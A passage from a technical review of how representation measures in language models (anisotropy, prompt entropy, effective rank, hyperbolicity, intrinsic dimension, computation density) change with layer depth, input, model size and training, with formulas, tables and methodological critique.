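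| Layer of GPT-2 | Average cosine | From the three strongest coordinates | From the other 765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.484 | 0.076 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.626 | 0.399 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.397 | 0.152 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 0.310 | 0.151 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.518 | 0.122 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.025 |

From layer 1 onwards, the average cosine in GPT-2 dips clearly in the middle layers, which means they are less anisotropic than the layers on either side by this measure. But the middle layers are the most anisotropic when measured by the variance share, as Razzhigaev and colleagues found.

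The difference probably comes from vector length. Cosine ignores length, and only 1.6% of random pairs include the first token of a passage, so they can shift the average cosine by at most about 0.03. The variance share weights each token by its squared distance from the average vector, so the first position alone can account for nearly all of it, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2's middle layer.

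The right side of the dip in cosine also has a narrow source, since three of the last layer's 768 coordinates supply almost the whole average. Timkey and van Schijndel, who call such coordinates rogue dimensions, removed the five strongest coordinates at each layer. The average cosine then never exceeded 0.25 in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet (another language model from 2019), and it varied much less with depth. Setting the dominant coordinates of GPT-2's last layer to zero barely changed the model's predictions, so a high average cosine there gives little information about what the model uses.

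These coordinates can also produce a false decline in usable information. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of how similar the words are. The raw vectors from the final layers matched the ratings poorly. When the researchers standardized each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the later layers matched the ratings as well as the middle ones or better. This changed the profile for the same model and text from a hump to something closer to a plateau.

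This could explain part of the late decline in the embedding studies, because many MTEB tasks also compare vectors by cosine. It is less likely to explain declines measured with trained classifiers, which can learn to give a dominant coordinate little weight.

### Two summaries of the same activations

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared several measures in four Polish-language Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked about 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. For each layer, Brzezinka tested how well each measure separated the two groups, using the AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random famous name and a random invented one in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A measure's AUROC curve can therefore peak at a layer where the measure itself is neither highest nor lowest.

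Two of the measures use the same numbers. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in a layer's feed-forward step at the last token of the prompt, and $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$. Then

$$\text{spectral entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{inverse participation ratio} = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Despite its name, this spectral entropy measures how activity spreads over individual units, not over singular values. Brzezinka also computed the effective rank of the hidden states across the whole prompt.

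For each measure and model, Brzezinka marked the layers whose AUROC was within 90% of the best, and then looked for depths that all four models had in common:

| Measure | Shared range of relative depth | Best AUROC in the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.34–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.48–0.77 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Entropy of the logit lens | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Inverse participation ratio | none | 0.91–0.98 |
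| Effective rank | none | 0.67–0.94 |

The result for effective rank is hard to interpret. In two of the models its best AUROC was below 0.70, about the level that Brzezinka's other dispersion measures reached by chance when the best layer was selected, so its best depth in those models is not meaningful. The result for the inverse participation ratio is more informative, because the measure worked well in every model and still had no shared depth range. It uses the same $p_i$ as spectral entropy, so the difference between the two must come from the formula alone.

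Clipping the activations also affected the results. Brzezinka clipped the largest 1% before computing the two measures, so that a few extreme values would not dominate. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, spectral entropy at layer 22 then had an AUROC of about 0.94. This fell to 0.51 with the largest 5% clipped and to 0.73 without clipping. Some other layer still did well under each setting, so the choice of clipping changed where the signal appeared but did not remove it.

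### Hyperbolicity

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how closely the distances between token vectors resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each way, one adds the distances within the two pairs, and then sorts the three sums as $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le s_{(3)}$. In a tree the two largest sums are always equal. The statistic is the departure from equality relative to the largest distance in the set:

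$$\delta_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s_{(3)} - s_{(2)}}{2\,\mathrm{diam}(X)}.$$

Yang and colleagues report that in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, their measure stays at about 0.995 across the middle layers and drops to between 0.55 and 0.68 at the last layer, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the middle layers are far from tree-like.

The reported numbers can't come from the printed formula. The triangle inequality limits $\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}$ to 0.5. For straight-line distances, which the paper uses, Ptolemy's inequality lowers the limit to $(2-\sqrt{2})/2 \approx 0.29$, the value for the corners of a square. Without the formula's factor of one half, the limit would be 0.59, still well below the plateau.

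The direction of the result is doubtful too. If one token's vector is extremely long, its distance to every other token is nearly the same. Each of the three sums then includes one of these distances, the differences between the sums are small by comparison, and $\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}$ should be close to zero. Massive activations occur through most of the depth of Qwen2.5-7B, so its middle layers should have low values. The data probably reflect a real change near the output, but the calculation needs rechecking before the plateau is treated as a hump in complexity.

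### Choices that can bend a curve

The effect of centring, or subtracting the average vector, depends on the layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each vocabulary item and measures how far these averages lie from their centre. In GPT-2, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. If all the averages lie at roughly the same distance from the centre, the centre's direction holds at least $1/(1+0.8^2) = 61\%$ of the total squared length in the earlier layers and $1/(1+0.3^2) = 92\%$ at the last. Without centring, the last layer would therefore look much more concentrated than the earlier ones, and a hump in anisotropy could turn into a late rise.

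Centring has its own problems when vectors differ in length. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) repeats the claim that the average cosine is zero for any data centred on the origin. That holds only approximately, and only if no vector is much longer than the rest. In the previous section's example, a prompt has a first token of length 1,000 and 99 perpendicular text tokens of length 1. Its average cosine is 0 before centring and 0.95 afterwards, because subtracting the average vector moves every text token ten units in the same direction. Researchers should therefore deal with outliers before centring.

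The squared effective rank can be calculated within each prompt, over the pooled tokens of many prompts, or over the prompt averages. All three calculations are valid, but they measure different things. If the tokens of each prompt lie along a single line, and the lines of 100 prompts are perpendicular to each other, the rank is 1 within each prompt and 100 for the pooled tokens, provided the prompts have equal total squared length. If every prompt instead contains the same 100 equally long, perpendicular vectors, the rank is 100 both within each prompt and for the pooled tokens, but 1 for the prompt averages, because they are identical. Pooling also doesn't reduce the BOS token's influence, because each added prompt brings another copy of nearly the same long vector.

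**Sample size.** A small sample limits how high the effective rank can go, and it also shrinks the differences between layers. For independent vectors from a normal distribution centred on the origin, the participation ratio measured on $n$ samples is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

With 100 samples, a layer with a true value of 1,000 would measure about 91, and one with a true value of 100 would measure 50, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Small samples therefore flatten the high parts of a profile but barely change very low values.

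The shape can depend on whether the embedding layer is included. GPT-2's average cosine simply falls and then rises if that layer is left out, but including it adds an initial rise from 0.484 to 0.626. In the hyperbolicity data, the embedding layer's median ranges from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the dataset, so it can make the curve start low or high. The last point may not be directly comparable with the others, because common software returns the last layer's vectors after a final normalization that it doesn't apply to the earlier layers' vectors.

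### What a claim of a U shape has to show

Economists and psychologists have argued about how to test for U shapes, and their methods apply here too. The usual approach is to fit a quadratic, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, and to declare a U if $c$ is statistically significant and the turning point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, show that this is too weak, because a curve that only levels off can pass. They require a significant slope of one sign at the lowest $x$ and a significant slope of the opposite sign at the highest:

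$$b + 2c\,x_{\min} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b + 2c\,x_{\max} > 0,$$

with both signs reversed for a hump. The weaker of the two results decides the test.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) objects that this test still assumes a quadratic. If the true curve is a logarithm, which never turns, a quadratic fitted to enough data can still show a significant turn. The journal version, *Two Lines*, reports false-positive rates of up to 100% in some scenarios. Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low values of $x$ and another to the high values, without forcing them to meet. A U shape requires both slopes to be significant and to have opposite signs. The procedure places the break between the lines to strengthen the weaker one.

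D-Rank's seven effective ranks for the value matrices of LLaMA-7B are a good test case. They rise from 118 in group 1 to 1,148 in group 14, then fall to 846 in group 16. The table shows the results of both approaches. The break between the two lines is fixed after group 10.

| Check for a hump | Estimate | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term | −7.3 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic, slope at group 1 | +158 per group | 0.004 |
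| Quadratic, slope at group 16 | −61 per group | 0.07 |
| Straight line, groups 1 to 10 | +90 per group | 0.03 |
| Straight line, groups 12 to 16 | −32 per group | 0.36 |

Under the usual approach, the profile would count as a hump, with a significant quadratic term and a peak near group 12. Neither stricter test confirms the hump at the 5% level. The rise is well supported, but the fall depends on the last group alone, and without it the highest value would be in the last remaining group.

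The true peak may also be in one of the nine groups missing from the table. Mi and colleagues say the effective rank of the value matrices is often above 1,000, but only two of the seven printed numbers are that high.

GPT-2's average cosines do pass the two-line check. They fall by 0.027 per layer over layers 1 to 8 (p < 0.001) and rise by 0.14 per layer over layers 9 to 12 (p = 0.03).

These p-values are only a rough guide, because the tests treat layers as independent observations and neighbouring layers usually resemble each other. The effective rank of one model on one text also has little random error, since repeating the calculation gives nearly the same number. The more important uncertainty is whether the shape would appear again with other calibration texts, training runs and models. A better study would compute the early and late slopes separately for each text, run and model,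 and test whether each slope keeps the same sign.

### The measures side by side

Intrinsic dimension has been measured in more than one study, but several other profiles come from a single study. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that three estimators of intrinsic dimension based on nearby points gave correlated results. Valeriani and colleagues report in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that intrinsic dimension rises in the first layers and then contracts in protein and image transformers, much like the main peak in language models.

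| Measure | Object measured | Typical shape with depth | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of weights combined with sample text | value matrices | steep rise, small fall at the end | one model in detail, seven of 16 groups |
| Prompt entropy, all tokens | residual stream within one prompt | dip in decoders, fairly level in encoders | several groups and many decoders, but a few long vectors cause most of it |
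| Entropy, effective rank or anisotropy with outliers removed or rescaled | residual stream, mostly text tokens | unclear; no deep dip, or a later and milder one | three studies, all of Qwen3 models, two with only two or three layers |
| Anisotropy as variance share, centred | residual stream, pooled tokens | hump in decoders, fairly level in encoders | many models in one study; outliers can reverse it |
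| Average cosine | random pairs of tokens | dip in GPT-2, mostly rising in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet | four small models; a few coordinates dominate |
| Effective rank, pooled tokens | residual stream across texts | dip, late rise, decline or plateau | studies disagree |
| Curvature | path from token to token | lower in the middle after training | two studies |
| Intrinsic dimension | one vector per passage | hump in the first half, often a smaller peak near the end | five decoders, with similar results in protein and image models |
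| Usable information | activations read by a probe | rise to a peak or plateau, often at or after the middle | many groups; the position depends on the task and the method |
| Logit lens | predictions from intermediate layers | late rise, sometimes a fall at the end | several model families |
| Damage from deletion | the model's predictions | very high at the first layer, low in the middle, variable at the end | many decoders; strongest for the first layer |
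| Hyperbolicity | distances between tokens in a prompt | high plateau, sharp final drop | one study of ten models, with values above the formula's limit |

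## How far the profile changes with the input, the model and its training

Even for a single measure, a depth profile can change with the text, the model or the stage of training. In decoders, the text hardly affects the layer where prompt entropy first drops, but it does affect the size of the drop. The position of the drop settles early in training, and later fine-tuning can raise or lower the curve.

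### Why the valley starts at the same layer for every prompt

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that, within a given model, the massive activation appears and entropy falls at the same layer for every prompt (layer 5 in Pythia-410M). They take this as a sign that the mechanism comes from the architecture rather than the input.

When every prompt begins with the same BOS token, the layer where that token's massive activation starts can hardly vary. The causal mask stops the first token from attending to anything but itself, so its vector at each layer is identical for all prompts. The fixed starting layer therefore gives no information about how the model treats different texts. The starting layer could vary in models where the massive activation falls on a later token, such as the first full stop in Mistral-7B, because that token's vector can depend on the words before it.

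The depth of the valley depends partly on the other tokens' vectors. When the first token's vector is much longer than the rest, the anisotropy is at least $M/(M+R)$, where $M$ is that vector's squared length and $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, which grows with each added token. An outlier of length 100 among text tokens of length 1 has 99% of the total squared length in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 50% in a prompt of 10,000. The valley should therefore be shallower on longer prompts. In Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M, the dominant direction's share fell from 88% to 33% as passages grew longer, which fits this prediction.

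Attention sinks also vary with the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured sinks on 20,000 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared the passages with the strongest sinks to those with the weakest. The two groups differed in sink strength in the middle and last layers but had nearly the same amount of mixing in the early layers. They attribute the variation to prompt complexity. But they chose the groups by sink strength, not by a separate measure of complexity, so the comparison shows only that sinks vary from prompt to prompt.

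### Two groups of prompts in the same layer

A curve of average entropy can hide large differences between prompts. In 2024 Skean and colleagues plotted the distribution of prompt entropy at different layers, using WikiText passages and prompts from a medical chatbot dataset. In some middle layers of the transformers they tested, Pythia and Llama 3, the distribution had two peaks. The split was pronounced for the medical prompts. Mamba, the state-space model they tested, didn't show two peaks.

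They looked for three possible causes:

- **Length.** Prompt length had no significant correlation with the split.
- **Content.** They read prompts from both groups and found a similar range of difficulty and medical vocabulary.
- **Familiarity.** The medical dataset and the Pile, on which Pythia trained, both contain articles from PubMed. A search found identical articles in the two collections, but these were spread evenly over the high-entropy and low-entropy groups.

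The cause is still unknown. None of these checks covered massive activations, which other researchers connected to prompt entropy only the following year. An outlier token that occurs in only some prompts could split them into two groups. Recomputing the entropies without the longest vectors would test this. An average that falls between two peaks describes few of the prompts.

### Repeated and random text

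Skean and colleagues also gave Pythia-410M abnormal text. In one test, they replaced a growing share of the tokens in each of 1,000 WikiText passages with a single token from that passage. Entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and they conclude that the model detects repetition and discards the redundancy.

Part of this fall would occur even if the model did not detect the repetition. If a passage has 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length, its entropy is 4.61. Making 50 of the tokens identical lowers it to 2.65 before the first layer. A fall in the middle layers is evidence that the model compresses repetition only if it is larger than the fall at the input.

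In a second test, Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. This raised entropy, most of all in the first few layers. In their later paper, they conclude that deeper layers are more robust to this kind of noise.

On prompts of 512 random tokens, Pythia checkpoints from the start of training had flat entropy across layers. In later checkpoints, entropy fell more and more near the final layers, whereas for ordinary text it falls in the middle layers. The input may therefore change where entropy is lowest as well as how low it goes. This result is hard to explain if the valley comes only from a massive activation at the first token, because that activation should lower entropy in the middle layers for random text too. The activation may have less effect in prompts this long, but the experiment doesn't separate length from randomness.

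### Different corpora

Intrinsic dimension once seemed to have no consistent shape across layers. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, measured it in three OPT models on more than 20 datasets, including film reviews, tweets, news and Java code. For most datasets, the curve was roughly flat. For a few, it rose in the early layers and again in the middle. On text that the OPT models had written themselves, it rose late, even when the researchers scrambled the text.

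Cheng's 2024 study with Doimo and others found a clear peak around layers 17 to 23 of OPT-6.7B, a model the 2023 study also tested. The two studies used different estimators and passages. In the 2023 study, several estimators gave differently shaped curves for the same tweets in OPT-6.7B, so its flat profiles are weak evidence against the 2024 peak. The differences it found between corpora are more useful because they appeared with a single estimator and model.

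The 2023 study also compared corpora by their peak intrinsic dimension, the highest value at any layer of OPT-6.7B. The peak tended to be higher for corpora with larger vocabularies (rank correlation 0.50) and for those that were harder to predict with the model (0.51). The average length of the texts and the total number of tokens had no significant effect. These results don't show whether the same properties affect which layer the peak occurs at.

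In their hyperbolicity study, Yang and colleagues found that results varied more between domains at the end of the model than in the middle. The four domains were mathematics problems, programming tasks, questions about what a pronoun refers to, and questions that test for common misconceptions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the medians for the four domains were almost identical in the middle layers, at about 0.995. They spread out at the last layer, where mathematics was lowest and programming highest.

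The middle layers may treat the four domains differently even though their scores are similar. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as bounded near 1, and scores this close to the maximum can hardly differ. The values also exceed the limit of the printed formula, as noted earlier. The differences between domains at the last layer are more informative, provided that the same calculation produced all the numbers.

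### A change of calibration text

For weight measures that depend on sample text, the natural test is to change the text and see whether the profile stays the same. Mi and colleagues changed D-Rank's calibration data from WikiText-2 to C4, but they compared only the perplexity of the compressed models. The effective ranks in their main text all come from WikiText-2. These are the results for LLaMA-7B with 20% of its parameters removed and two layers per group:

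| Calibration text | Method | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | Basis Sharing | 7.74 | 15.03 |
| WikiText-2 | D-Rank | 7.45 | 13.73 |
| C4 | Basis Sharing | 10.90 | 11.53 |
| C4 | D-Rank | 9.99 | 11.07 |

D-Rank's perplexity depends heavily on the calibration text. Calibrating on C4 instead of WikiText-2 raises its perplexity on WikiText-2 by 34% and lowers it on C4 by 19%. With either calibration source, D-Rank outperforms Basis Sharing by about 4% on text from that source and by 8 to 9% on text from the other.

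These results don't show whether the hump in effective rank remains when the calibration text changes. Calibration text affects which directions the truncation keeps as well as how many, so perplexity could change this much even if every layer kept the same rank. The profile could also change shape without much effect on perplexity, because D-Rank allocates rank by the square root of effective rank and then shifts it between types of matrix. A table of effective ranks under both texts would settle this.

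### How much computation an input needs

Two studies from 2026 examine how much of a model's computation a given input requires. Both treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are the tokens' vectors after each step and the edges are the inputs to those vectors: the residual connection, the output of a feed-forward step, or what one attention head carries from one token to another. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer gives about 5 million edges.

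The method starts from the last token's final vector and works backwards, keeping the edges that carry the largest vectors. It then sets all the other edges to zero and compares the model's new predictions $\hat{P}$ with the original ones $P$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|P(v) - \hat{P}(v)\big|.$$

This error is 0 when the predictions agree exactly and 1 when they have no overlap. Measuring it with different shares $s$ of the edges gives a curve, and the computation density is the area under that curve, $\rho = \int_0^1 \delta(s)\,ds$. The density is 0.5 if the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the share grows from 0 to 1, and 0.05 if it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 by the time 10% of the edges are in place.

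In January 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues concluded in *Sparse or Dense?* that computation is generally dense, but in May they reported pervasive sparsity in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*.

| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Importance of an edge | size of the vector it carries | that size as a share of everything entering the same node |
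| How the error falls | about linearly as edges are added | steeply up to 1% of edges, then slowly |
| Edges needed for the most likely token | about 30% in OLMo2-7B | about 0.1% |
| Average correlation of density between models | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with the model's uncertainty | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.37 |

The new importance score is probably a major reason for the reversal. Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs tend to get larger towards the end of a model, so a single cut-off on absolute size would keep many late edges while dropping early ones that later layers depend on. The new score avoids this by comparing each edge only with others entering the same node. The May study also used a different search method to choose edges, so the score may not explain the whole change.

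The 0.1% figure makes the computation sound sparser than it is. Over 99% of the graph's edges are attention edges, each covering one head and one pair of tokens, whereas a feed-forward edge represents a whole feed-forward network applied to one token. In Qwen3-14B-Base, feed-forward edges make up about 20% of the 0.1% core. If the same proportion held in the 100-token example, the core would include about 1,000 of the graph's 3,200 feed-forward edges, or nearly a third of the model's feed-forward computation.

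The May study breaks down the subgraphs of Qwen3-14B-Base by depth. The smallest consist almost entirely of final-layer edges, because the search begins there. In the subgraph with 0.1% of the model's edges, about 80% of those edges come from the first half of the layers. Larger subgraphs draw increasingly on later layers and on attention. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that early layers supply a rough prediction and later layers refine it.

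This distribution favours the first half of the model, so it is neither a dip nor a hump. A partial explanation is that early layers have to process every token in the prompt, while the last layers matter mainly for the final token, from which the model predicts the next one. Kervadec and colleagues cite work by Csordás and others in which skipping the second half of the layers had little effect on predictions further ahead.

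The two studies agree more closely on which inputs need more computation. In both, density was higher when the model was less certain of the next token, though the correlations were weak. It was also higher when the predicted word was rare. In the May study, the correlation between a token's frequency and the computation it needed ranged from −0.45 to −0.22 across models.

The effect of context was less consistent. For the January study, Kervadec and colleagues had five models continue 660 short prompts by 30 tokens each. As the text grew longer, density tended to fall in three models and stayed fairly level in the other two. The moderate correlations between models suggest that density reflects something about the text itself. But density measures how much computation one prediction needs, so a high value doesn't imply that any particular layer holds more information.

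### Encoders, decoders and state-space models

Entropy curves differ a lot between types of model, with a valley in decoders and fairly level curves in encoders. The advantage of intermediate layers for text embeddings is more widespread. In their 2024 study, Skean and colleagues compared average scores on MTEB tasks from the last layer with those from the best layer for each task:

| Model | Type | Last layer | Best layer |
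|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | transformer adapted for embeddings | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia-410M | decoder | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M | state-space model | 46.9% | 50.9% |

The gain was as large in Mamba as in Pythia, although Skean and colleagues describe Mamba's entropy curve as much flatter. This is further evidence that a layer can produce good embeddings even when the entropy curve has no deep dip.

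Skean and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer of five image transformers. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but kept rising through the last layer in the other four. They conclude that autoregressive training is the main cause of the intermediate peak.

But two of those four, BEiT and MAE, learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, much as BERT fills in hidden words. BERT's intermediate layers beat its last layer on embedding tasks, while the intermediate layers of BEiT and MAE did not beat their last layers in classification. So the training objective alone can't explain when intermediate layers beat the last one, and the type of data or the choice of test must also matter.

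### Small and large models

Within one family, size mostly changes how pronounced the profile is. Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In the larger ones, entropy dipped further across the layers and the path from one token's representation to the next was smoother. They think this is because larger models are better at extracting relevant features. Longer outlier vectors would also deepen the dip, if larger models have them, and the entropy measurements can't distinguish the two explanations. The smoother path is harder to attribute to one outlier.

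Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32-task embedding test on larger decoders. Scores peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where they were 10 to 20% better than in early or late layers. Intermediate layers therefore have an advantage in larger models as well as small ones, though the range is too wide to show exactly where the peak is.

Intrinsic dimension changes little with model size. Each token's vector has 1,024 entries in OPT-350M, 2,048 in OPT-1.3B and 4,096 in OPT-6.7B. Cheng and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens for most datasets, and that the curves across layers had similar shapes in all three models, with slightly higher values in the larger ones.

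Results can differ more between model families than between model sizes. In the hyperbolicity data, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the last-layer median by 0.029 in the base Qwen2.5 models and raised it by 0.035 in the Qwen2.5-Math models. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the median ranged from 0.429 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.633 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured different effective ranks in Qwen and LLaMA models of comparable size.

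### When the pattern appears in training

In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, the entropy valley, the attention sinks and the long BOS vector all appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the three continue to occur together until training ends. The step number is approximate because it comes from saved checkpoints.

In the checkpoints that Skean and colleagues measured, the valley in Pythia-410M keeps deepening until the end of training, though its position seems to be set very early. Both models with a known starting point belong to the Pythia family, and other families may follow a different schedule.

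### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's prompt entropy curve. Skean and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with two LLM2Vec versions of it. The first, which allows attention in both directions and has two stages of further training without labels, had higher prompt entropy than the original. The second, which adds a stage of training on labelled examples, had lower prompt entropy than the original. Both versions were better than the original at giving similar vectors to a text and a misspelled copy of it, so a model's embeddings can become more robust whether its prompt entropy rises or falls.

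**Chain-of-thought training.** Skean and colleagues also claim that chain-of-thought fine-tuning, which trains a model on step-by-step solutions, reshapes entropy in the middle layers. They compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math and found that entropy was higher in the math model and varied less between examples. They conclude that the training helps the model preserve context for multi-step reasoning.

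The comparison can't establish this, because Qwen 2.5-Math also had additional pretraining on mathematics, which could have raised its entropy even without step-by-step solutions. The published curves also plot entropy against sequence length, not depth, so they don't show which layers changed. A better experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on full solutions and another on final answers alone, then compare their entropy layer by layer.

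**Specialized models.** The hyperbolicity study compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. These are the medians at the last layer, where lower values mean that distances between tokens are more like distances in a tree:

| Domain | Base | Instruct | Coder | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.549 | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.600 |
| Programming tasks | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.438 | 0.694 |
| Pronoun reference | 0.648 | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
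| Common misconceptions | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.624 |

Programming has the highest value of the four domains in the base model and the lowest in the coding model. Mathematical training had no matching effect, since the value for mathematics problems is higher in the mathematical model than in the base model.

 Mathematical training had no matching effect, since the mathematical model's value for mathematics problems is higher than the base model's.

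Yang and colleagues repeated the programming comparison on code that the models wrote themselves. The coding model again had the lower value, in 45 of 50 cases. The difference remained after they rescaled every token's vector to the same length, so a few very long vectors can't be the cause. The difference between the models therefore looks robust, despite the problem with the absolute values.

A change in a layer's activations doesn't imply that the model's new behaviour depends on that layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares two quantities at each layer of fine-tuned models. One is how much attention has changed, and the other is an estimate of how much the layer's components affect the output. To measure how evenly each quantity is spread over the $L$ layers, the paper divides each layer's value by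 the total to get a share $p_\ell$, and computes

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell \log_2 p_\ell,$$

which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 when a single layer accounts for everything. Across all the models and tasks tested, the spread was substantially lower for the estimated effect on the output than for the change in attention. Fine-tuning had altered attention in many layers, but the components that mattered most for the task were concentrated in a few.
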